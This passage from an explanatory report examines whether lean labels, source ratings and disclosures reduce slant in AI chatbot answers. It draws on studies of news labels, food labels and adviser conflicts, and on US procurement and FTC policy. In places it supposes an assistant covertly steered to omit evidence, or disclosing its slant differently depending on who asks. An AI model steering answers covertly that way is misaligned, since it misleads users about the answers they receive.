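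Alerts about search results have also worked well. In 2017 Robert Epstein and colleagues published experiments in which 3,600 people in 39 countries used a search engine that ranked pages favouring one election candidate above pages favouring the other.

| What participants saw | Shift in voting preferences towards the favoured candidate |
|---|---|
| Biased ranking, no alert | 39.0% |
| Biased ranking with an alert | 22.1% |
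| Biased ranking with a more detailed alert | 13.8% |
| Results that alternated between the candidates | None |

The alerts also led people to click on lower-ranked results and spend more time on them. This may be why they worked better than outlet labels, since anyone who saw the alert could scroll down to the other candidate's pages. If an AI answer about the death penalty leaves out deterrence, users can't scroll down to find it unless the assistant adds it. Alternating the results, which in effect removes the slant, worked better than either alert.

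The conditions were extreme because the researchers rigged the search rankings, and opinions move more easily when people know little about the candidates. The percentages therefore don't predict what happens in everyday searches, but the comparison is still informative. Detailed alerts reduced the shift in opinions more than plain ones did, and balanced rankings reduced it the most.

In 2020, Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross found that labeling the Russian channel RT as state-funded could reduce the effect of its election misinformation, but only when the label was too prominent to miss.

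### Whom people trust

NewsGuard's shields didn't change trust in the media as a whole or in specific outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable. The estimated effects were below 0.05 standard deviations. Many readers may ignore labels. *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility* (Peacock, Masullo and Stroud, 2022) found in two experiments that labels attracted little attention and didn't affect how credible a story seemed. People remembered a label better when it explained what type of story they were reading.

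Where labels do affect trust, they can increase it. *The Effects of Opinion Labels on News Source Credibility Online*, a doctoral dissertation, found that marking a piece as opinion made the news source seem more credible, because the label showed that the outlet kept news and opinion apart. Users might similarly trust an assistant more for admitting its slant. That trust could be deserved, but it would also extend to the slanted answer.

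Trust in a label also depends on whether it matches the reader's politics. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, had 1,000 people rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines. Some saw bias labels from Ground News, a service that collects such ratings. Others saw the same labels with left and right reversed, ChatGPT's verdict on accuracy, or nothing. The genuine bias labels made headlines seem more accurate when the labels matched the reader's politics, but readers discounted labels that didn't match. The genuine labels were also less persuasive to conservatives than to liberals and moderates.

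ChatGPT's verdicts influenced readers across the political spectrum, raising their accuracy ratings for headlines it called accurate and lowering them for headlines it called inaccurate. The comparison with Ground News isn't quite fair, because participants were asked to judge accuracy, which "inaccurate" addresses directly and "leans left" does not. Still, the result suggests that many people would accept an AI's judgement of the news, which is useful if the AI is fair but risky if it shares the slant it is supposed to report.

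*Media Bias Detector* (2025) also found that most members of the public who tried its tool for labeling bias in news coverage said they trusted the labels. Their trust did not fall when they learned that AI produced the labels, and it rose when they heard that people were also involved. The experts who tried the tool were more doubtful.

### Distrusting the rater, and trusting whatever has no label

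A label does little for readers who think the rater is biased. In April 2023, Twitter labelled the American public broadcaster NPR "state-affiliated", the term it used for Russian and Chinese government outlets, even though NPR makes its own editorial decisions and gets very little of its money directly from the federal government. This gave readers good reason to question Twitter's other labels, such as the one on Russia's RT. NPR stopped posting on Twitter, which soon dropped its labels for state media.

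Fact-check warnings have some effect even on people who distrust fact-checkers. In Martel and Rand's analysis, warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 12.9% among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, which is less than half the average reduction but still worthwhile. A lean label may be easier to dismiss, because whether a story leans left is more a matter of judgement than whether a quotation is fake.

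Labels can also mislead people about unlabeled items. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues named this the implied truth effect. If some false headlines carry a warning, readers may assume someone has checked the rest. In one of their experiments, people who saw no warnings would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. Among people who saw a "false" stamp on some headlines, the figure was 16.1% for stamped headlines and 36.2% for false headlines without a stamp.

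These figures give a rough idea of how many false headlines a checker must catch. Each stamp reduces willingness to share by 13.7 points, and each missing stamp increases it by 6.4 points. If p is the share of false headlines that get a stamp, the stamps reduce sharing overall only if:

13.7p > 6.4(1 − p)

This gives p > 6.4 ÷ 20.1, or about 32%. The true threshold could be lower, because people who see few stamps probably draw weaker conclusions from a missing one. The effect also doesn't always appear. Katherine Clayton and colleagues found that "disputed" and "rated false" tags had no effect on belief in untagged headlines.

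The implied truth effect is a problem for an assistant that shows a notice only on topics with a measured slant. Users may take the absence of a notice as a sign of balance, even on topics that nobody has tested. Pennycook and colleagues eliminated the effect by also marking some true headlines as true, so that people could no longer assume an unmarked headline had passed a check. An assistant could similarly distinguish "tested and found balanced" from "not tested".

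A false claim of balance may do more harm than no label. In their second experiment, Bruchmann and colleagues gave some partisan articles an accurate label and others a false "leans centre" label. The accurate label made no real difference to the credibility of left-leaning articles (4.86 out of 7, compared with 4.84 without a label), but the false centre label raised it to 5.19. There was no clear effect of this kind for right-leaning articles, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Still, it is a reason to set a stricter standard for calling an answer balanced than for calling it slanted.

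### The Los Angeles Times's automatic labels

In March 2025 the Los Angeles Times began adding a feature called Insights to opinion pieces on its website. Software from the company Particle placed each piece on a five-step scale from left to right. A system from Perplexity, an AI search company, summarised the argument and added opposing views. The paper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, presented the feature as a way to show readers more viewpoints. The newsroom did not write or edit the AI-generated text.

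The feature ran into trouble within a day or so, over a column by Gustavo Arellano about the Ku Klux Klan's history in Anaheim, California. Under "different views", the AI wrote that local histories had sometimes described the Klan of the 1920s as a response by white Protestants to social change rather than a movement driven by hate. Many readers took this as a defence of the Klan, and the paper removed Insights from the column.

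Arellano said the AI was right that local people had played down the Klan. The sentence was roughly accurate as history, but the heading presented it as the other side of an argument. A feature meant to correct one-sidedness had created false balance. An assistant that automatically listed the arguments missing from its answers could make the same mistake, because it would have to judge which ones deserved a mention.

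A less serious problem was that the lean labels could be uninformative. The software rated a piece about the dangers of unregulated AI in historical documentaries as "Center Left". Readers probably couldn't do much with that label, since neither party has a well-known position on documentaries. "Warns against AI in documentaries" would have been a better description, though readers could have learned that from the headline.

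The newsroom's union objected that AI analysis without editorial checks would do little to build trust in the media. That is plausible, but the episode mostly shows how journalists and critics reacted and doesn't show whether ordinary readers learned anything from the labels on less sensitive articles.

### Source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini

About 9% of US adults told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that they often or sometimes got news from AI chatbots. Only 24% of the people who get news this way found it easy to tell what was true. Ratings of the sources that chatbots cite could help these readers, and some of those sources deserve a warning. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that four chatbots were tested with more than 3,100 questions and that 35% of answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled media. NPR's *We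 tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test conducted with NewsGuard, found that AI answers generally cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them.

An extension that NewsGuard announced in May 2026 puts a score beside each source in ChatGPT and Gemini. TASS, the Russian government's news agency, gets 15 out of 100 and a warning to "proceed with maximum caution". The extension covers more than 13,000 sites and costs $4.95 a month after a free trial. People who pay for it presumably care about sources already, but the trial by Aslett and colleagues suggests that people who read a lot of unreliable news are the most likely to benefit.

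Another limitation is that chatbot readers see the score later. On a search page, a low score can stop someone from clicking. In a chatbot, the score appears after the assistant has chosen its sources and blended them into an answer, so the reader has to work out which sentences depend on the low-rated source. But the score sits beside the answer, so more people may notice it than noticed the shields in search results.

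The ratings would have to identify partisan sites that look like local newspapers. In NewsGuard's September 2026 audit, 48.2% of 168 election answers cited such sites, and only one answer disclosed this. According to Novaknown, ChatGPT cited such a site in 70.8% of its answers, Copilot and Perplexity in 54.2%, Claude in 50%, Gemini in 41.7%, Meta AI in 37.5% and Grok in 29.2%. In 7.7% of all the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

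These figures are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot. If so, ChatGPT's lead over Claude is 17 answers to 12, which could easily be chance. NewsGuard also built its prompts around 12 known partisan sites, so its results are not evidence that half of all election answers cite one.

Left-leaning lookalikes appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period, so the gap doesn't show that the chatbots preferred the left. The two figures add up to exactly 48.2%, which implies that no answer offset a lookalike from one side with one from the other.

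NewsGuard sells ratings and also offers a chatbot that draws only on publishers it has rated as reliable, so it could gain users if people lose faith in other companies' chatbots. Its analysts wrote the audit, which Politico published without repeating the test. None of this makes the counts wrong, and an NPR reporter found something similar. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's responses included sites of unknown origin that were targeting key House races, while Google's products did not promote them.

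Reliability scores are a poor fit for these sites. One of them, The Alaska Independent, registered its web address on May 30, 2026, less than four months before the audit appeared. A rater needs time to find and assess a new site, and some readers may take the lack of a score in the meantime as a good sign. Once the site has a score, readers still can't tell from it which side the site supports.

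Telling readers who owns a site would be more useful. The Juneau Independent, a genuine local news outlet, found that a group called American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind The Alaska Navigator. An assistant that cited the Navigator could add "published by One Nation, a Republican-aligned group". This wouldn't require calculating a score or deciding where the political centre is, but someone would have to find out who owns the site, and the owners of the sites in Huo's report are still unknown.

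## What nutrition labels and conflict-of-interest disclosures show

Many governments require food companies to list calories and professional advisers to reveal their financial interests, so researchers have had decades to study whether disclosure works. Supporters of disclosure tend to cite nutrition labels, which have led some food companies to change their recipes. Critics cite experiments in which advisers gave worse advice after disclosing a conflict of interest, though the two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to.

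### How much shoppers respond

Calorie labels slightly change what people choose. Cochrane's *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food*, a 2025 review, pooled 16 randomised studies of 9,850 people. With labels, people chose meals with about 1.8% fewer calories, or 11 fewer in a 600-calorie meal. Cochrane, a network that reviews health research, is confident about this result. It has little confidence in the finding that people ate 5.9% fewer calories, because most of the studies behind it were short and took place in laboratories.

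An earlier review found larger effects. Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors*, combined 60 studies from 11 countries and found that labelling cut people's energy intake by 6.6% and their fat intake by 10.6%, and increased the vegetables they ate by 13.5%. Labels had no significant effect on saturated fat, fruit or whole grains. Many of the studies were not randomised, according to Tufts University's *Front and center* (2018), so Cochrane's 1.8% is the safer figure.

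Labels also have less effect in shops than in laboratories. Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*, tested four labels in French supermarkets for ten weeks. They labelled products in 40 shops, left 20 unchanged and analysed nearly 1.7 million purchases. On average, the effects were 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. The most effective label, Nutri-Score, improved the nutritional quality of the labelled food that people bought by 2.5%. Shoppers bought 14% more of the healthiest products but no fewer of the unhealthy ones.

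Most of the evidence on AI warnings comes from experiments in which researchers showed the warning to people who were paying attention. If the 48% reduction in Orchinik and Rand's experiments shrank 17-fold in everyday use, it would be less than 3%. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor, but it would be unwise to promise users a reduction close to 48%.

The largest effects in real shops come from Chile. In 2016 it became the first country to require warning labels across packaged foods, with black octagons on products high in sugar, calories, salt or saturated fat. In *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) tracked breakfast cereal sales at the country's largest food retailer. They also surveyed 1,500 people in Argentina about how much sugar and how many calories they thought each cereal contained.

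Warning labels only slightly and temporarily reduced sales of cereals that people already knew to be unhealthy. Labelled cereals that people had wrongly believed to be low in sugar and calories lost 40% of their sales relative to unlabelled ones and did not recover. A label showing which way an AI assistant leans should likewise matter most when it contradicts what users expect. Truth Search, the Truth Social chatbot that scored as liberal, would be a good candidate for one.

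A label is less useful when nearly everything carries it. In *Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025) found that 59% of spending in their data was on types of food in which virtually all products had a warning or virtually none did, so warnings couldn't help people choose between products of the same type. A "leans left" label would have the same problem if almost every assistant received it, and in Hall's first survey almost every company's models would have.

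### How food companies respond

*Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat* (Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues, 2024) reports results from Chile that look even larger. In the third year of the law, households bought 36.8% less sugar from products over the legal limits than earlier trends would have predicted. Their total sugar purchases did not fall by that much, because they bought more of other products. The law also restricted advertising and banned the sale of products over the limits in schools. Some of the fall came from companies changing their recipes rather than from shoppers choosing differently, since a product was no longer counted once its maker had cut the sugar enough.

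Barahona and colleagues found that, across all foods, Chileans bought 9% less sugar and 6% fewer calories per dollar spent. Both shoppers and companies contributed. *Changes in the amount of nutrient of packaged foods and beverages* reports that the share of products over at least one limit fell from 51% to 44% after the law took effect. Cereal makers cut sugar concentration by 11.5%, and many stopped just below the limit.

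Companies made more changes where the changes were easier. They reformulated virtually all the yogurts that had been over a limit but only 5% of the cookies. Yogurt makers can replace sugar with cheap sweeteners, whereas a cookie may crumble without it. Shangguan and colleagues found a similar pattern in other countries. Labelling reduced artificial trans fat in products by 64.3% and sodium by 8.9%, but had no significant effect on sugar or total calories. Artificial trans fat and sodium are both additives, which are probably easier to remove. Each of these estimates comes from only three or four studies, and there is little research on companies' responses in much of the world. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* reviewed 39 articles, more than half of which concerned Australia and New Zealand.

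When food labels lead companies to change their recipes, even people who never read the labels benefit. In an economic model of the Chilean cereal market, Barahona and colleagues estimated that the benefit to consumers was 70% larger when companies could reformulate than when only shoppers responded. This is the best argument from food labels for labelling AI answers. A label showing which way an answer leans could be worth having even if few users read it, if developers corrected the slant to avoid the label.

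A label meant to make companies reformulate may need a stricter limit. In the same model, shoppers benefited more from a stricter limit than from the most informative one. The stricter limit cut sugar intake by a further 38% because it gave companies more reason to reformulate. For assistants, this would mean putting notices on smaller slants than users would care to read about. But graders make mistakes about small slants, so a stricter limit would also produce more false notices, a problem that barely arises when a laboratory measures sugar.

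### Simple and detailed labels

The food research doesn't clearly show that simple labels work better than detailed ones. Tufts University reports no consistent difference between types of label, or between voluntary and mandatory ones. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* (Song, Brown and colleagues, 2021) found that colour-coded labels were better at steering people towards healthy products, and warnings were better at putting them off unhealthy ones. But 95% of its studies took place in laboratories, and the comparisons between labels were inconsistent.

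Two of the four French labels, Nutri-Score and SENS, rated each product as a whole. They were simpler than the other two, which showed energy, fat, sugar and salt separately. Nutri-Score won, but SENS did worst of the five labels tested in a laboratory experiment that Dubois and colleagues describe. SENS marked products with coloured triangles and advice on how often to eat them. Nutri-Score shows the whole scale from A to E, in colours from green to dark orange, and enlarges the product's own grade. Surveys in the shops suggested that Nutri-Score worked because people noticed it and could use it to rank products.

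A lean label should therefore show how large the lean is. "Gave only the case for abolition in 7 of 10 tests" does this, but "leans left" could mean a slight slant or an extreme one. The bar in Hinterreiter's news experiment was ambiguous in the same way. Food packets can combine simplicity with detail by carrying a grade on the front and a table of nutrients on the back. Similarly, an assistant could put one line beside the answer and keep the list of missing arguments behind a click.

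### Advisers who disclosed and then exaggerated

The best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire comes from an experiment with jars of coins. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advisers more biased, and that listeners don't discount the advice enough. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives a full account of the experiment.

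The researchers recruited 147 students and assigned each to be an adviser or an estimator. Advisers knew that each jar held between $10 and $30. In each of six rounds, they examined a jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator then read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed its value. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. The other two groups earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and for one of these groups, the estimator saw a note in large bold type disclosing this incentive.

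| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, hidden | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
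| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers inflated their suggestions by $3.32 over what they privately believed when their conflict of interest was hidden, and by $7.10 when it was disclosed. Disclosure made estimators a little more sceptical, but not enough to offset the extra inflation. It raised the average suggestion by $4.00, while the gap between the suggestion and the estimator's guess grew by only about $2.50. As a result, estimators made larger errors and earned less, and advisers earned more, although the differences in pay narrowly missed statistical significance.

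Cain suggests two reasons why advisers exaggerated. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may strategically inflate it to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who "has been warned", an effect called moral licensing.

Estimators who read the disclosure made larger errors, even though their average guess almost exactly matched the jars' average value of $18.16. Students tended to undervalue the coins, and the inflated advice happened to push them towards the truth. But their individual guesses were too high or too low by more.

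Cain acknowledges the problem and describes a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of local houses. Advisers kept the same partner for four rounds, so they had some reputation to protect, and they had to write out the disclosure by hand, but they still exaggerated. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers' suggestions averaged about $204,000 when they had no conflict, $236,000 when the conflict was hidden and $255,000 when it was disclosed. The finding that disclosure makes advisers more biased therefore looks better supported than the finding about how much it hurts listeners.

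In another experiment directly relevant to lean labels, Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high (or too low). Others read only that the person "may have been trying" to push them one way or another, or that the number was random. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and none of the notices made a significant difference. With only about 14 students for each combination of suggestion and notice, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, like Orchinik and Rand's experiments, it gives no sign that naming the direction helps people more than a general warning does.

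People find it hard to correct for a bias when they don't know what an unbiased answer would look like. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, identified one remedy, which was to show people biased and unbiased advice side by side. An assistant could do this by putting a balanced answer next to the slanted one, but it would be simpler to give only the balanced answer.

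### What disclosure does to the listener

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, describe people who trusted advice less after learning of a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would have signalled that they distrusted the adviser. A patient may find it awkward to refuse a treatment just after the doctor has admitted to earning money from it. This problem probably matters much less for AI, since users can ignore a chatbot's answer without offending anyone.

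Disclosure can also hurt honest advisers. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments, with 1,766 participants, on advisers who gave good advice but had to disclose a conflict of interest. Participants thought worse of these advisers' characters, even when they had enough information to see that the advice was good. A permanent "leans left" label could likewise make users think worse of an assistant's balanced answers.

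Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that not every experiment finds that disclosure backfires, and that feedback, penalties and professional norms may reduce the harm. But they argue that disclosure looks best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real bias is often harder to see, even for the person who has it. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research finding that doctors considered drug company gifts less influential than patients did.

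The same criticism applies to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure, which told people that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim. It applies less to DiGiuseppe and Robison's milder warning, which reduced persuasion without claiming that the chatbot meant to hide its aim.

### When disclosure works

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure usually fails. It works only if people read, understand and apply information about unfamiliar decisions, and many would rather not study them at all. Disclosures also pile up, so a notice that might be worth reading on its own becomes one of hundreds. They think simplifying the notices doesn't solve this, because the decisions themselves are complicated. The line under a chatbot saying that it can make mistakes is the sort of notice they criticize.

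*Full Disclosure* (2007), an earlier book by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, offers the best reply. It agrees that many transparency policies fail, but finds that some succeed by fitting into what people already do. People have to get the information when they are making a choice, in a form they can use immediately. Enough of them then have to choose differently for companies to notice, and the companies have to respond by improving what they sell. One of the book's examples is the letter grade for hygiene in the windows of Los Angeles restaurants. Diners see the grade at the door and can easily eat somewhere else, so a restaurant with a poor grade has a reason to clean its kitchen.

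A label showing which way an answer leans would reach users at the right time, but it's less clear what they would do next. A shopper who sees a warning on one cereal can easily choose another. In Chile, people did switch between similar products, but they hardly moved from one type of food to another. Switching assistants is a bigger step, and people who mostly use theirs for work or homework are unlikely to do it over one answer about the death penalty. A button that showed the strongest case for the other side would give them an alternative closer to the shopper's, and developers could see how often people used it.

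### How far the comparison with AI holds

Calories have an agreed unit, so two laboratories that test the same cereal should get nearly the same number. Slant has no such unit, as the widely varying results for GPT-5.5 showed. The food term "ultra-processed" is a better comparison. The new US definition, published in December, focuses on ingredient lists (Zimmerman, 2026, *Trump admin releases first federal definition of ultraprocessed foods*). Nutrition experts don't agree on what the term should cover, according to Mayne (2026), in *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods*. Mayne, a former official at the US Food and Drug Administration, reads the draft as including yogurt thickened with pectin, a fibre that occurs naturally in citrus fruit. She also says no country yet requires foods to carry an "ultra-processed" label.

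Sugar can be measured in grams, but Chile's legislators still had to decide how much was too much. Anyone who labels slant has to make that kind of decision and also choose what to measure. Like an ingredient list, a label such as "leaves out deterrence" tells readers whether something is included, not how much of it there is. This avoids part of the problem, since a reader can check whether the deterrence argument is there.

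Like food companies, developers can change their products, sometimes easily. In Hall's survey, instructing models to be neutral reduced the slant that people perceived. But an assistant that performs well on 30 test questions may still lean on the next one, whereas a reduced-sugar cereal has less sugar in every bowl. Developers could also add balanced-sounding phrases instead of the missing arguments, much as food companies replace sugar with sweeteners. Testers could reduce both problems by changing their questions regularly and counting arguments instead of judging tone.

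The comparison with human advisers breaks down in a way that favours labels. In the coin-jar experiment, disclosure could have reduced the influence of biased advice only if:

added discount > added exaggeration

Listeners discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but advisers exaggerated by $4.00 more, so listeners' guesses rose. An assistant has no guilt to relieve or commission to protect. If a separate program labels a finished answer, the label adds no exaggeration because the answer doesn't change. Any discounting by users then reduces the slant's influence, though they may also discount the accurate parts of the answer.

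This may not hold if the model writes the label itself. Language models predict each word from the words before it, so a model that opens with "This answer leans towards abolition" might write a more one-sided answer than it otherwise would. Researchers could test this by comparing answers that have the label at the top, answers that have it at the bottom and answers without one. Until they do, it would be safer to add the label after the answer is complete.

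Developers, unlike their models, can feel excused by disclosure. Once they have told users about a slant, they may feel less obliged to fix it, just as Cain's advisers may have felt free to exaggerate. But the evidence for moral licensing comes from individuals playing for a few dollars, and a company with many employees and a public reputation could behave differently. Chilean food companies, for example, did not respond to warning labels by adding more sugar.

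A likely reason for the difference is that food companies could get rid of their labels by changing their products. A cereal maker that cuts the sugar enough no longer has to print the octagonal warning label. An adviser who earns a commission has to disclose it however good the advice is, so the disclosure gives the adviser no reason to improve. The notice "AI answers may be biased" has the same problem, because it stays on the screen whatever the developer does. A notice that answers about the death penalty lean one way would be more like the octagon if it were removed once the answers passed a new test.

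## Who should write the disclosure and whether governments may require it

The assistant, its developer, an outside rater or a government could run that test and write the notice. Each has different information about the assistant and different reasons to slant the description. US law also treats them differently, because the First Amendment restricts what a government can make a company say but not what companies and raters choose to say.

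### Four possible authors

An assistant could easily write a new disclosure for every answer. But a model's disclosure about itself could change depending on who is asking, just as its answers do. Assistants are better suited to pointing out a disputed word in a question, because the user can immediately see whether the objection is fair.

Developers know the most about an assistant's slant because they can read its instructions, search its training text and run thousands of tests before release. Only they can fix the slant. They also have the most to lose from a blunt label, so a company that writes its own will probably keep it vague.

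Outside raters have less reason to flatter an assistant, but they can't see how the developer built it. *Comments of the R Street Institute* (Purnell and Thierer, 2026), a filing from a free-market think tank, argues that outsiders already do enough. It cites the Washington Post's test of chatbots and compares such tests to video game reviews, which can alert buyers to a game's politics without any government mandate. The comparison is reasonable for people who look for such tests, but someone who has never suspected a slant won't look. The Post's figures also depended heavily on how it ran the test. Raters need readers' trust too, and the political fights over commercial source ratings show how easily they can lose it.

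A government could make all companies publish the same information in the same format, even those that would never volunteer it. But governments care what assistants say about them, so it is risky to let governments judge slant. The US government has tried two approaches since 2025, first as a customer and then as an enforcer of consumer law.

### What the US government asks of the models it buys

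President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. Agencies received detailed instructions that December in memorandum M-26-04, by the White House budget director Russell Vought. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, sets out the order's two principles:

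- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be nonpartisan, and developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into their answers unless the user prompts those judgements or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

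The exception makes the neutrality principle close to a disclosure rule. A company could sell an agency a model that argued for abolishing the death penalty if users asked it to or could easily see its instructions, but not if the company had secretly instructed it to do so.

The word "intentionally" excludes much of the slant that researchers have measured. If a model's answers lean towards abolition only because its training text did, nobody has encoded a judgement on purpose, so the neutrality principle doesn't require the company to disclose the slant.

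Under M-26-04, agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They can also ask for the system prompt, political bias test results, and details of any changes the company made to comply with the rules of a government other than the federal one. Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A vendor that refuses to correct a breach can lose its contract. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

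Most of these documents help procurement officials choose a model. They would do little to help a civil servant reading a single slanted answer, and the memorandum doesn't apply to the assistants the public uses.

The exception for visible judgements may not last. In June 2026 the government proposed a standard contract clause based on the same principles. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), from a technology policy think tank, quotes a passage of the clause that bans intentional partisan judgements without repeating the exception. If the final clause also omits it, a vendor could no longer comply by disclosing a slant.

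Governments have wide freedom to decide what they buy. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups that criticize the order, still write that it "may well be permissible" for the government's own purchases. They object to its list of unwanted ideas, which includes critical race theory and systemic racism, because the list shows which side's slant the administration had in mind. They worry most about what happens when the government applies the same thinking to everyone else's assistants.

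### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

A second executive order, number 14365 of December 2025, required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain how that law applies to AI models. On July 1, 2026, the commission published a draft, the *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which covers companies that market AI systems to anyone, not just to the government. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and the commission does not appear to have finalised or withdrawn it since.

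The legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* gives the standard test. A company deceives if it says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect their decisions about the product.

The FTC argues that AI companies advertise their assistants as tools that give the best answer they can, so consumers have a "reasonable expectation" of truthful and accurate output. It concludes that a company that steers answers towards some other goal without saying so is likely to deceive them, whatever its motive and even if a state law required the steering. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that the proposed policy targets deliberate design, so hallucinations (confident false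 statements that a model makes up) would not by themselves count as deception.

A company may be able to avoid deceiving anyone by describing its model's aims truthfully, provided it makes clear that it is putting other objectives ahead of the ones users asked for or would expect. The notice could not be in the fine print, and the more it contradicted what users expected, the more prominent and persistent it would have to be.

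### The case for the proposal

The proposal applies an old rule against deceptive advertising to AI assistants. Suppose a company advertises its assistant as truth-seeking but secretly tells it to play down any evidence that executions deter murder. Its customers are getting a different product from the one advertised, and they can't discover this by reading the answers, because they can't see what was left out. The FTC would let the company either keep the instruction and disclose it, or remove it and say nothing. This is a mild remedy for the deception, and it still allows openly conservative and openly progressive assistants.

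Bilal Sayyed, a former director of the FTC's policy planning office who now works at TechFreedom, accepts much of this. Sayyed (2026) agrees that motive is irrelevant, so a company can't excuse hidden steering by saying it was protecting its reputation or following a state law. He also thinks the FTC is right that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service doesn't correct a false impression.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, wants the commission to go further. Its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) asks for a notice on any answer that relies heavily on media controlled by an adversarial state. The FTC already expects people who recommend products to reveal hidden ties to the seller, and FDD sees an undisclosed link to the Russian or Chinese government as the same problem. Few users would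 find that link themselves. FDD cites a Pew Research Center study in which people who saw an AI summary in Google clicked on its sources only 1% of the time.

FDD's notice has an advantage over a lean label because nobody would have to decide whether the cited claim was true or which side it helped. A reader can check a notice such as "This answer relies on TASS." Someone would still have to decide which states count as adversarial, and that list would be political. FDD's examples of governments that use state media to influence AI models include Turkey, a NATO ally, as well as Russia and China. The notice would work better for sources the assistant has just looked up than for training text, where it is hard to tell which documents shaped an answer.

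The FTC's evidence about what consumers expect is thin. Its claim that people accept AI answers without further checking more than 90% of the time comes from an Anthropic report, which found that 8.7% of users checked important facts and claims in their conversations with Claude. As Szóka and colleagues point out, the other 91% may be busy or not care enough to check. The figure might also miss people who checked an answer on another website. Even if people completely trusted an assistant's facts, that would not prove that they expect political balance.

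### Whether there is an original answer to return to

The proposal's title refers to "the suppression of accuracy", which suggests that a model has accurate answers until someone interferes with them. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF reply that no such unaltered model exists, because a model that has only learned from its training text is no use for most tasks, and making it useful always involves human judgement. They say accuracy is a meaningful measure for a medical tool that classifies scans with known diagnoses, but not for a chatbot's behaviour as a whole or a search engine's ranking. ZwillGen, a technology law firm, makes a similar argument in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026).

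Fisher and colleagues argued for disclosure because neutrality is impossible. The same premise supports an argument against requiring disclosure, and both arguments can be right. If every model reflects its developer's choices, there is no neutral version that the FTC can tell a company to restore. The FTC also can't easily decide which companies need a warning, because on this view all of them steer users.

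But the argument doesn't protect a company that lies about a particular choice. If a developer says it gives its model no political instructions and the system prompt contains some, the statement is false whether or not a neutral model is possible. The FTC would only have to compare the statement with the prompt to establish that.

### Why a government can require facts more easily than beliefs

The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak. In 1943 the Supreme Court ruled that schools could not force children to salute the flag, and courts have since applied that principle to many kinds of compelled speech (speech required by law). Advertising is a partial exception, and two cases define its limits.

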